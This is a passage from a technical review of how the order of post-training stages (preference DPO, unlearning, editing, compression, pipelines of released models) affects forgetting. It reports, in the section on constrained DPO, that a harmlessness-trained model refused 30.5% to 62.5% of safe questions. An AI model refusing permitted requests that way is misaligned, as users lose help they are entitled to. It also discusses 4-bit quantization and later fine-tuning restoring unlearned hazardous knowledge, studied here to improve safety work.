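- PKU-SafeRLHF also covers helpfulness and harmlessness, but many of its harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, which gives a much stronger training signal.
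- UltraFeedback has ratings for instruction following and honesty, which reward many of the same qualities.

Each stage made one pass through its data, which ranged from 1,878 pairs for coherence to up to 9,000 for the HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF objectives. Every run used the same learning rate, random seed and β (0.3).

The researchers measured each checkpoint's reward margin relative to the original model. Suppose the original model's log-probability for the better response in a pair is 4 below that for the worse one, and training narrows the gap to 2. The reward margin is 0.3 times the change in the gap, or 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Relative preference accuracy is the share of test pairs with a positive margin, with half credit for a margin of zero. The pair in this example counts as correct even though the model still assigns the worse response a higher probability. The original model scores 50% because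 its margin is zero on every pair, and a score of 60% means that training moved 60% of the pairs in the right direction.

The table gives relative preference accuracy for each objective. The first column of figures comes from a model trained on that objective alone, and the other two come from models trained on both objectives in the data set.

| Data set | Objective | Alone | Both, this one first | Both, this one last |
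|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 67.0 | 61.4 | 59.7 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 66.1 | 55.4 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 86.1 | 80.1 | 83.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 66.0 | 57.0 | 59.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 95.6 | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 67.3 | 57.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 85.1 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 82.4 | 84.1 | 86.0 |

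On HH-RLHF, training for harmlessness and then helpfulness gave better scores on both objectives than the reverse order. On HelpSteer2, each attribute scored higher when it was trained last. Across the four data sets, six of the eight objectives scored higher when trained last, and the exceptions were the two harmlessness objectives.

These differences between orders are small, averaging 1.8 points with a maximum of 3.8. A single seed cannot establish gaps of about two points. Even without variation between training runs, a score near 60% on 1,000 test pairs has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the HelpSteer2 tests have only 422 and 527 pairs. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) also reports only one run of each order of safety DPO and another stage, and presents the comparison as purely descriptive. The HH-RLHF result should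 be read with the same caution.

### Large forgetting with small order effects

Forgetting was often much larger than the order effect. On HH-RLHF, helpfulness fell by 10.7 points during later harmlessness training. Reversing the order raised the final helpfulness score by only 2.4 points, because the model trained on harmlessness first still finished 8.3 points below a model trained on helpfulness alone.

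Harmlessness training alone lowered helpfulness from the original model's 50% to 38.1%. Helpfulness training then added 19.7 points, more than the 16.1 points it added when it started from the original model.

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained on one objective with reward models trained on a mixture. The mixed models often did much worse than the specialized ones, which suggests that objectives also interfere when trained together. The conflict also depended on the test, since models trained on harmlessness were better than those trained on helpfulness at spotting responses that were only superficially helpful.

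### Compatibility and signal strength

The UltraFeedback objectives, instruction following and honesty, are so compatible that training on one has nearly the same effect as training on the other. Instruction-following data alone raised honesty to 84.3%, and honesty data alone raised instruction following to 85.8%, slightly above the 85.1% from instruction-following data. The second stage therefore moved the model in the same direction as the first, and neither order caused forgetting.

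The single-stage results of Bhandari and colleagues suggest that forgetting can be anticipated from how the second objective's data, used alone, affects accuracy on the first objective. In three of the eight cases, that data alone had raised accuracy by more than 20 points, and the model forgot nothing. In the other five, the effect ranged from −11.9 to +1.4 points, and forgetting ranged from 5.6 to 10.7 points. Forgetting occurred even when the objectives did not conflict. Verbosity training alone raised accuracy on coherence by only 1.2 points, but lowered it by 9.0 points when it followed coherence training.

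Bhandari and colleagues attribute the stability of harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF to its strong signal. After its own training stage, harmlessness had an average reward margin of 14.07, compared with 0.93 on HH-RLHF. But training on the PKU helpfulness data alone raised harmlessness to 73.5%, so the later stage could be expected to reinforce harmlessness regardless of signal strength. Verbosity is a better test of their explanation because coherence training alone slightly reduced it. Verbosity also had a large margin, 4.05, and lost only 7% of it, but its accuracy fell by 6 points. A strong signal seems to help an objective survive later training but does not guarantee it.

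The effect of a strong objective on a weaker one is clearer. Coherence gained 16.0 points when trained alone but only 8.6 when trained after verbosity. PKU helpfulness gained 17.3 points alone and 7.3 when trained after harmlessness. When the weaker objective came first, it lost 9 to 10 points in the next stage, so it ended between 57% and 60% whether it was trained first or second. Plaut found a similar imbalance in agents, where safety training dominated in both orders.

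In one case, when harmlessness was trained after helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin doubled from 0.62 to 1.23, but accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. This can happen when some pairs improve a lot while the margins of many others fall below zero. If the margins were normally distributed, these figures would imply that their standard deviation rose from about 1.4 to 6.6. A strong second stage may therefore weaken an earlier preference mainly by widening the spread of its margins, with large gains on some pairs and large losses on others.

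### Which preference pairs change

To see which pairs changed, Bhandari and colleagues used a second margin, the model's average log-probability per token for the better response minus that for the worse one. Unlike the reward margin, it doesn't use a reference model. They sorted the first objective's test pairs by their margin after stage 1 and divided them into four equal groups. In the table below, a positive change means the preference for the better response became stronger in stage 2.

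| First objective, then second | Pairs that improved | Change, weakest quarter | Change, strongest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness, helpfulness | 47.5% | −0.025 | −0.009 |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, harmlessness | 39.3% | 0.000 | −0.093 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, coherence | 60.9% | −0.011 | +0.083 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, verbosity | 43.1% | +0.035 | −0.019 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, helpfulness | 71.8% | +0.032 | +0.151 |
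| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness, harmlessness | 51.3% | +0.017 | +0.064 |
| UltraFeedback: instruction following, honesty | 80.8% | +0.106 | +0.805 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, instruction following | 78.3% | +0.019 | +1.027 |

Almost every run strengthened some preferences and weakened others. On UltraFeedback, the strongest preferences gained the most, and on HH-RLHF, the strongest helpfulness preferences lost the most.

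The HH-RLHF pattern could be partly regression to the mean. Some pairs reach the top quarter because of chance effects in the first training run, which any further training will tend to undo. Regression to the mean cannot explain the UltraFeedback result, where the strongest preferences moved even further from the average. The strongest quarter may also contain many preferences that the original model already had, so losses there are not necessarily losses of what the model learned in stage 1.

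The choice of margin can reverse a conclusion. Coherence training reduced the average reward margin for verbosity, but the per-token margin improved on 60.9% of pairs. The reward margin sums log-probabilities over the whole response, so it depends on length, and the two responses in a verbosity pair presumably differ in length more than those in most other pairs.

### Do the two objectives pull in opposite directions?

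Bhandari and colleagues conclude that drift or an imbalance between the signals explains forgetting better than direct opposition between the two objectives' gradients, which is probably not the main cause. During stage 2, they repeatedly measured the cosine of the angle between the current gradient and the first objective's gradient on a fixed batch. The cosine is −1 for opposite directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and 1 for the same direction. The averages for the eight runs ranged from −0.007 to +0.028, which the researchers call suggestive evidence.

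The UltraFeedback runs show that a cosine near zero is weak evidence against interaction between the objectives. The second stage raised the first objective's reward margin by 6.9 and 7.8, but the cosines were only +0.004 and −0.001. A measurement that missed such strong cooperation could also miss opposition. Noise is a likely reason, because each gradient has about 84 million components and comes from a small batch. Unrelated noise in two long vectors pulls their cosine towards zero even when the underlying averages agree or conflict. Measuring the cosine between two batches of the same objective would show how high it can get despite this noise.

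The optimizer can also move the weights in a direction that the current gradient doesn't support. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) studied this in fine-tuning with Adam in *A Step Towards Forgetting*. Three model families assigned less and less probability to the set of previously learned answers. The current gradient opposed this decline, but the optimizer's record of past gradients pushed towards it, so comparing only current gradients would miss this source of forgetting.

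The bracket can be nonzero even when the gradients are exactly perpendicular, as the second section showed. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that curvature is often the main factor in how much a model forgets tasks it already performs well.

Bhandari and colleagues also compared the trained LoRA matrices before and after stage 2. The weights moved by 4.5% to 16.1% of the length of the stage 1 adapter, in a direction almost perpendicular to it. This is weak evidence about the two objectives, because the stage 1 adapter consists mostly of random starting values. LoRA normally starts one matrix in each pair at random and the other at zero. With 224 pairs of rank 32, the random values alone have an expected length of √(224 × 32/3), or about 48.9, and the reported lengths after stage 1 were 48.8 to 49.4. A new update will be nearly perpendicular to a random vector of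 that size whether or not it reverses what the model learned in stage 1.

These measurements cover only the LoRA weights, which are about 1% the size of the full model. They neither prove nor rule out direct opposition.

### Constraining the second stage

A second stage can also take the first objective into account explicitly. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, require the average reward on each earlier objective to stay above a threshold while the model learns a new one. For two objectives, this leads to a loss of

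$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\varphi_2 - \alpha\beta\,\varphi_1\big),$$

where

- $\varphi_2$ is how much more stage 2 has raised the log-probability of the better response than that of the worse one, according to the second objective;
- $\varphi_1$ is the same quantity for the change that stage 1 made, on the same two responses;
- α sets the importance of the first objective, and α = 0 gives ordinary sequential DPO.

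$\varphi_1$ is positive when both objectives favour the same response, which gives the pair more weight in training, and negative when they disagree, which gives it less. With α and β both at 0.1, as in the experiments, a pair with $\varphi_1 = 50$ starts with a weight of 0.62 and a pair with $\varphi_1 = -50$ starts with 0.38, whereas DPO starts both at 0.5. Computing the extra term requires only log-probabilities from the two earlier models, not a reward model or stored data from the first stage.

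Lou and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They added refusals to the PKU data to increase the conflict between the two objectives, then trained for helpfulness first and harmlessness second. GPT-4 judged the responses. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the constrained model beat ordinary sequential DPO.

| Test | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
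| HH-helpful | 81.5 | 81.5 |
| AlpacaEval (helpfulness) | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| HH-harmless | 41.9 | 57.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (harmlessness) | 40.5 | 54.3 |

With the constraint, the smaller model kept much more of its helpfulness but was somewhat less harmless. The larger model did better on both measures with the constraint, because ordinary DPO had overfitted to very simple harmless responses. In a separate test of the 7B model on 200 safe questions, the version trained with ordinary sequential DPO refused 30.5% to 62.5%, depending on how long the harmlessness stage had run, while the constrained version refused none.

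On the original PKU data, Lou and colleagues trained for harmlessness first. The constrained model won 76% to 77% of comparisons on harmlessness and 53% to 56% on helpfulness, so the constraint protected whichever objective came first. The results show that the constraint reduced forgetting, but not whether it reduced the order effect, because they did not train both orders on the same data.

An artificial test with four objectives shows how far ordinary DPO can depart from the ideal case. Each objective rewarded a different special token, so a single response could satisfy all four. After four stages of ordinary DPO, the tokens appeared in 10.7%, 1.3%, 0% and 99.7% of responses, in training order. With the constraint, they appeared in 98.0%, 77.7%, 64.7% and 83.3%, and half of the responses contained all four.

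In the ideal two-stage calculation, the constraint raises the weight on the first reward only from 1 to 1 + α. At α = 0.1, this 10% increase is too small to explain such a difference. Under the exact theory, ordinary DPO should also retain the earlier objectives, so its failure here comes from how practical training departs from that theory.

### Three or more objectives

Other projects train models on longer sequences to test ways of reducing forgetting. *OrthAlign* (2025) uses harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness in turn, and *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses six preference data sets. *STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 objectives, ranging from accuracy and candor to creativity. The STAGE paper compares its method with reinforcement learning on all 15 objectives from the start, and with an adapted version of Lou and colleagues' method, run in one order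 and in the reverse order. The table gives average scores on 16 tests.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.78 | 52.38 |
| One objective at a time | 6.63 | 23.05 |
| One at a time, reverse order | 5.23 | 14.83 |
| All 15 from the start | 39.32 | 57.59 |
| STAGE | 44.81 | 62.93 |

The order changed the Llama score by 8.2 points, but both sequences left the model far worse than before. On a test of toxic-comment detection, the Qwen model fell from 49.1% to 4.6% in the first sequence. This is far below random guessing between two labels, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. The result is also a weak test of the original constrained method, because Tong and colleagues adapted it to a shared training budget and used separate data sources in place of separate objectives. All scores come from single runs with automated judges.

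STAGE adds objectives to the reward one at a time and keeps the earlier ones. It adds the next objective when recent rewards have stabilized or a time limit expires. STAGE ranks the objectives by how slowly and erratically they improve in a short trial run, then starts training with the hardest, such as creativity and reasoning quality. On the Qwen model, using this ranking raised the average from 42.22 to 44.81. Tong and colleagues leave testing the reverse order under the same method to future work, so it remains unclear whether starting with the hardest objectives is better than starting with the easiest.

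## When should unlearning and knowledge editing be applied?

Developers often apply unlearning and knowledge editing to a finished model, because a fact has gone out of date or a test has revealed dangerous knowledge in the model. They may then need to compress the model to run on cheaper hardware, or fine-tune it for a customer. Kolbeinsson and colleagues compared both orders for pairs of editing, unlearning and compression methods. For editing or unlearning combined with ordinary fine-tuning, most of the evidence covers only one order.

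### How the methods work

Let $L_f$ be the SFT loss on the text to forget, and $L_r$ the SFT loss on the text to keep. Gradient ascent (GA) minimizes $-L_f$. This objective has no lower bound, since a probability can always move closer to zero. A long run can therefore destroy the model's ability to write at all. Gradient difference (GD) minimizes $-L_f + \lambda L_r$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of $L_r$.

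Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations at one layer towards a random direction when the text is about the unwanted topic, and penalizes any change in those activations on other text.

MEMIT, a knowledge-editing method, changes many facts at once. It finds activations that would lead the model to give each new answer, then makes small changes to several middle layers to produce those activations. Ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA can also edit knowledge if the training data consists of the new facts.

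Compression reduces the memory and computation a model needs. Pruning sets some weights to zero. The pruning method Wanda removes weights that are small and receive weak inputs, and SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so a 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. GPTQ quantizes a weight matrix column by column, while AWQ protects the weights that most affect the activations.

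### Editing and unlearning in both orders

Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested 417 compositions, mostly on Llama-3 8B. They scored edit success from 0 to 1 by comparing the model's answers with the new facts, and averaged the scores over 10 batches of 50 edits. They measured unlearning with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. A lower WMDP score means better unlearning. The original model scored 58%, and guessing would give 25%.

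| Editing method | Unlearning method | Edit success, edit first | Edit success, unlearn first | WMDP, edit first | WMDP, unlearn first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | GD | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| MEMIT | GD | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| LoRA | GD | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuning | RMU | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| MEMIT | RMU | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| LoRA | RMU | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

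The order sensitivity of edit success was between 0.40 and 0.67 with GD and at most 0.01 with RMU. Switching from GD to RMU would therefore help a developer more than keeping GD and looking for the right order. With GD and LoRA, neither order works, because unlearning after editing mostly erases the edits, and editing after unlearning raises the WMDP score back to 0.54, which reverses about seven-eighths of the unlearning.

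Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that the order sensitivity of edit success stayed near zero when RMU and MEMIT changed overlapping layers. In their earlier test, RMU changed only the third layer and MEMIT changed layers 4 to 8, so the methods could have combined well because they changed different layers. They attribute the result to the precision of both methods, which alter the model's response to particular inputs and leave its response to most others unchanged.

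### Order-free error

Order sensitivity can be low even when a combination works badly in both orders. For example, fine-tuned edits had a success of 0.00 when applied before GA and 0.07 when applied after it, so their order sensitivity was only 0.07. Kolbeinsson and colleagues therefore also report order-free error, which is how far the better of the two orders falls short of a perfect score, in this case 0.93. For a range of settings, such as several levels of compression, order-free error is the area above the higher of the two orders' score curves.

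The paper's text defines order-free error using the maximum of the two curves, but its printed formula uses the minimum, which would describe the worse order. The reported values follow the text. MEMIT combined with Wanda had an edit success of 0.70 in one order and 0.95 in the other, and the results table lists an order-free error of 0.05, whereas the minimum would have given 0.30.

### Editing and compression

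The next table gives edit success with 4-bit quantization or with 25% of the weights pruned. Kolbeinsson and colleagues calculated the sensitivities before rounding, so some differ by 0.01 from the gap between the two rounded scores.

| Editing method | Compression | Edit first | Compress first | Order sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | GPTQ | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| LoRA | GPTQ | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
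| MEMIT | GPTQ | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning | AWQ | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| LoRA | AWQ | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| MEMIT | Wanda | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.24 |

GPTQ and AWQ both reduce the weights to 4 bits, but edits made by fine-tuning should come before GPTQ and work about equally well before or after AWQ. As with unlearning, the choice of method matters at least as much as the order.

Some of the order effect measured in these comparisons may come from an extra round of compression. Most compressed models have to be decompressed before editing, so the researchers compressed them again afterwards. "Compress first" therefore includes two rounds of compression, while "edit first" includes only one.

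A general benchmark can miss order effects. With MEMIT edits and Wanda pruning, order sensitivity was 0.24 on edit success but 0.00 on MMLU, which tests general knowledge. However, the 0.24 result depended on the pruning level and the model. With 35% of the weights pruned instead of 25%, edit success was 0.85 and 0.86 in the two orders, and at 25% the effect almost vanished on Mistral 7B and Yi 9B. Fine-tuned edits with GPTQ quantization are a better example, since reversing the order changed edit success by about 0.35 and MMLU by only 0.01.

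### Should unlearning come before compression?

Kolbeinsson and colleagues advise developers to unlearn before compressing. Most of their WMDP scores support this, again with 25% pruning or 4-bit quantization.

| Unlearning method | Compression | WMDP, unlearn first | WMDP, compress first | MMLU, unlearn first | MMLU, compress first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | SparseGPT | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
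| GD | Wanda | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| GD | GPTQ | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| GD | AWQ | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| RMU | SparseGPT | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| RMU | Wanda | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| RMU | GPTQ | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| RMU | AWQ | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The case for unlearning before compression is strongest for GD with pruning and for RMU with GPTQ. GD with GPTQ is an exception, because quantizing first kept MMLU at 0.56 instead of 0.32 and raised WMDP by only 0.03. That result needs a repeat run, because MMLU was 0.52 after GD alone but 0.35 when GD was followed by 8-bit quantization, which barely changed the original model. The gap may mean that the GD models differed from run to run.

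The advice changes when all three interventions are combined. Kolbeinsson and colleagues tried all six orders of compression (Wanda), unlearning (RMU) and editing (MEMIT), and recommend applying them in that order. On the base model, this order gave the highest MMLU score (56.4%) and an edit success of 99.2%, but its WMDP score of 30.8% was the second worst. On the instruction-tuned version of the same model, it ranked fourth for edit success (86.7%) and the other order that ended with editing ranked fifth, so the recommendation to edit last doesn't hold there. A developer who cares most about removing hazardous knowledge has better reason to follow the pairwise advice.

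#### When quantization restores what unlearning removed

Unlearning before quantization has a danger of its own. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that 4-bit models tended to recover the forgotten knowledge, while 8-bit models behaved much like the uncompressed ones. *QUAIL* (2026) explains this with the rounding rule for N-bit quantization,

$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w - w_{\min}}{\Delta}\right) + w_{\min}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^N},$$

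where w is a weight, $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\max}$ are the ends of the range, and Δ is the distance between neighbouring values.

Suppose that weights range from −0.08 to 0.08 and that unlearning moves one of them from 0.031 to 0.033. With 4 bits, the quantization step Δ is 0.01 and both values round to 0.03, so quantization erases the change. With 8 bits, Δ is about 0.0006 and the two values stay distinct. If most weights behave this way, the unlearned and original models are nearly identical after 4-bit quantization. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) adds that the changes are small by design, because large ones would damage the knowledge the model should keep.

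Whether quantization undoes unlearning depends on the unlearning method. In the table above, RMU and GD both kept their effect on WMDP after 4-bit quantization. The method in *KUDA* (2026), which alters the model's internal representations, also kept its effect at 4 and 8 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) instead looks for weights in a flat region of the forgetting loss, where rounding errors do little harm. On a test with news articles, this made unlearning more robust while altering only about 0.1% of the weights. Whatever method they choose, developers should test the compressed model they plan to release for the unwanted knowledge.

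### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

The effect of unlearning may also depend on which training stage taught the knowledge. To test this, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) built the DUAL benchmark in *Anatomy of Unlearning*. It has 28,600 questions about Wikidata facts that Llama-3.1-8B could already answer, with a popularity score for each fact. They applied unlearning to the pretrained model and to a copy that had first gone through SFT on all these questions and answers.

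Besides GA and GD, they used negative preference optimization (NPO), which keeps only the rejected-response term of the DPO loss. Its gradient shrinks as the unwanted answer becomes less likely, so the whole model is less likely to collapse than with GA.

The next table shows results for 482 popular facts about cities. ROUGE-L measures the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the reference answer, and another language model scores the accuracy. Lower scores mean more forgetting.

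| Unlearning method | Pretrained, ROUGE-L | Pretrained, accuracy | After SFT, ROUGE-L | After SFT, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.766 | 0.915 | 0.935 | 0.862 |
| GA | 0.918 | 0.804 | 0.206 | 0.261 |
| GD | 0.908 | 0.817 | 0.220 | 0.254 |
| NPO | 0.922 | 0.793 | 0.364 | 0.276 |

Unlearning removed most of the popular facts from the SFT model but few from the pretrained one. Borisiuk and colleagues conclude from the higher ROUGE-L scores that the pretrained model learned the popular facts better during unlearning. But the judge's scores fell, so unlearning may have changed the wording of the answers without improving the knowledge behind them.

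They recommend a preliminary SFT step on the facts to be forgotten, which in their tests made forgetting smoother and kept 10% to 50% more of the other knowledge. The step did not always help keep other knowledge. When Llama unlearned popular facts at the learning rate in the table, the SFT model's ROUGE-L on other city facts fell by 0.14 to 0.26, whereas the pretrained model's hardly changed. On Gemma 7B, the SFT step made two of the three methods, GD and NPO, almost useless for forgetting popular facts. ROUGE-L on those facts stayed above 0.96 in the SFT model, whereas in the pretrained model GD reduced it from 0.70 to 0.14 and NPO reduced it to 0.43.

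The extra step also has drawbacks. A developer would have to train the model on the material it should forget, which is unattractive if that material is dangerous. Two other unlearning benchmarks require preparatory fine-tuning, which *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found substantially reduced the model's ability to follow instructions before any unlearning took place. Some methods may not need the extra step, since *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) reports success on both pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge.

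DUAL compares "SFT then unlearning" with unlearning alone, so it does not measure an order effect. SFT after unlearning would teach the forgotten facts again, because the SFT data contains them. A useful test of both orders would leave those facts out of the SFT data.

### Does later fine-tuning bring unlearned knowledge back?

SFT after unlearning can restore the unlearned facts even if the training data doesn't contain them. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), unlearning a set of news articles lowered the model's MMLU score. Ordinary instruction tuning then restored the model's general ability, but also its memory of the articles. The instruction data was unlikely to contain the articles, so the knowledge had apparently stayed in the weights.

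Fine-tuning after unlearning does not always fully restore the removed knowledge. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models on harmless Wikipedia text and found that their WMDP scores stayed well below the original model's. How much knowledge returns therefore seems to depend on the unlearning method, the kind of knowledge and the fine-tuning data.

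In tests with facts about fictional authors, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that similarity of sentence structure in the later data predicted the return of forgotten answers better than a shared topic, which researchers had assumed matters most. An earlier benchmark had compared data sets of different sizes, so the more relevant data also gave the model more training. With equal training, most of the advantage of relevant data disappeared. Yoon and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the unwanted material in many different forms before unlearning reduced the later return and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

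*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why unlearned knowledge can return during later training. It treats the model's output as a mixture of a part that expresses the unwanted knowledge and a part that doesn't. Unlearning can reduce the weight of the part that expresses the knowledge while leaving that part intact, and later training can increase its weight again if the gradients favour it. The theory covers only knowledge that came from fine-tuning, so it can't yet explain why knowledge from pretraining returns.

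These results give developers a reason to unlearn late, or at least to test for the unwanted knowledge again after every later stage. They do not show that unlearning last produces a better model overall. In the news experiment, a model that finished with unlearning would have kept the damage to its general abilities. To compare the two orders, researchers could apply the same instruction tuning before unlearning in one model and after it in another, then measure general ability and the unwanted knowledge in both.

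### Do edits survive later fine-tuning?

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested whether edits survive fine-tuning in 254 configurations of models, editing methods and fine-tuning methods, and found that most edits weakened. On the zsRE question set, which Kolbeinsson and colleagues also used, fine-tuning reduced edit success by an average of 29% of its earlier value with LoRA and 38% with full fine-tuning.

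The averages hide large differences between editing methods. When Llama 2 was fine-tuned with LoRA after 100 edits, edit success fell by 9.7 percentage points for MEMIT and 35.4 for AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit is designed to preserve existing knowledge by confining its changes to directions that hardly affect it. Cheng and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning can overwrite those directions without penalty. But when the loss hardly depends on a direction, training also tends to change the weights little along it, so this explanation needs a direct test.

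In a few cases, edit success stayed level or rose. Full fine-tuning of GPT2-XL after 1,000 MEMIT edits raised it by 3.4 points, although the training data was unrelated to the edited facts. Freezing the edited layers and fine-tuning only the others weakened the edits more than fine-tuning the whole model did.

Cheng and colleagues tested only editing followed by fine-tuning, so they measured how well edits persist but could not compare the two orders. Editing last is still a sensible default, since an edit takes far less computation than a fine-tuning stage and is easy to repeat. However, edits made after fine-tuning have not yet been shown to leave the fine-tuned skill intact.

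### Unlearning before or after safety training

Safety training usually teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, while unlearning tries to remove the knowledge needed to answer them. The main argument for using both, given in *ConceptGuard* (2026), is that adversarial prompts can bypass refusals. *ConceptGuard* still treats unlearning as unproven because current methods may only hide the knowledge.

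No published experiment appears to compare unlearning before safety training with unlearning after it. The existing work applies unlearning to models that have finished post-training. *SoSBench* (2025) reports that RMU reduced harmful answers from two such models, Zephyr and Mixtral, but may have hurt their performance on science-heavy tasks. *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (2025) uses unlearning to strengthen an aligned model against adversarial prompts and finds that holding a large share of the neurons fixed during unlearning made the model much safer.

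Unlearning after safety training might disrupt refusals, since the inputs it targets are often ones that a safe model should decline. Safety training after unlearning might bring back some of the removed knowledge, as other harmless fine-tuning has done. An experiment comparing the two orders should record whether the model gave a harmless answer because it declined or because it lacked the knowledge, a distinction that *SoSBench* makes. Otherwise, the two orders could receive the same safety score for different reasons. The difference matters because a model that only declines may still reveal the knowledge to someone who gets past the refusal.

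## How do developers order pipelines of many stages?

Released models can go through as many as eight stages after pretraining, which allows far more orders than a two-stage experiment does. Developers usually explain the order they chose in their technical reports. Some mention an alternative order, but few give scores for one.

The table shows the stages of six released models. RL stands for reinforcement learning, and RLHF for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

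| Model | Stages after pretraining |
|---|---|
| OLMo 3 Think | SFT on reasoning, DPO, RL |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | SFT on reasoning, SFT on instructions, DPO, RL |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT on reasoning, RL on reasoning; then, from the pretrained model again, SFT on mixed data, RL on mixed tasks |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Training on data from separate specialist models, RL on all tasks together |
| Nemotron-Cascade | SFT, RLHF, then RL on instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering |
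| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | SFT, RL on instruction following, RL on three mixed tasks, distillation, RLHF, then RL on long documents, code and software engineering |

### OLMo 3 and the case for DPO in the middle

OLMo 3 Think and its forerunner, Tülu 3, both apply SFT first, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* reports that reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT, which shows that DPO is useful preparation for reinforcement learning. But the comparison removes DPO instead of moving it, so it can't show whether DPO would work as well after reinforcement learning.

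The developers added the instruction-following model's extra stage for a different reason. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the environmental impact of developing OLMo 3, reports that SFT on reasoning improved this model's mathematics and code without making its responses longer. The developers also removed reinforcement-learning prompts that the model already solved too often. A fair test of another order would have to repeat this filtering, because a different starting model would solve different prompts too often.

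Verma argues for the same order (SFT, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning) based on what each method teaches. SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste through a learned judge, and reinforcement learning teaches judgment through a program such as a unit test. Verma does not measure the effect of this order. Verma's measured failures, such as a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, concern reward design.

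### DeepSeek's return to the pretrained model

DeepSeek-R1 was trained in four stages, but *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes the second SFT stage as starting again from the pretrained model. About 600,000 of the examples in that stage are reasoning responses, which the developers collected from the model that had just finished reinforcement learning. Another 200,000 cover other tasks, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) confirms that these came from the SFT data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.

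The final model is therefore trained on text from the model that the first round of reinforcement learning produced, but it doesn't inherit that model's weights. The second SFT stage can't overwrite those weights, though it may fail to teach everything the earlier model had learned.

*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives a purpose for each stage. The first SFT stage stabilizes the start of reinforcement learning, and the second improves writing, role-playing and other general tasks. The last stage improves helpfulness and harmlessness while refining the model's reasoning. The review puts the first SFT data set at thousands of examples, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, puts it at more than 100,000. According to the book, Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed the same general recipe.

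DeepSeek-V3.2's developers also used training data to transfer skills between models. Starting each time from the same pretrained checkpoint, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each domain, including mathematics, programming and search. They then used the specialists to generate training data for the final model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that training on this data brought models to just below the specialists' level, and that further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

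That last stage combines reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. The developers say that merging them balances performance across domains and avoids the catastrophic forgetting common in multi-stage training, but they give no comparison with training on the three in succession.

### NVIDIA's sequence of domains

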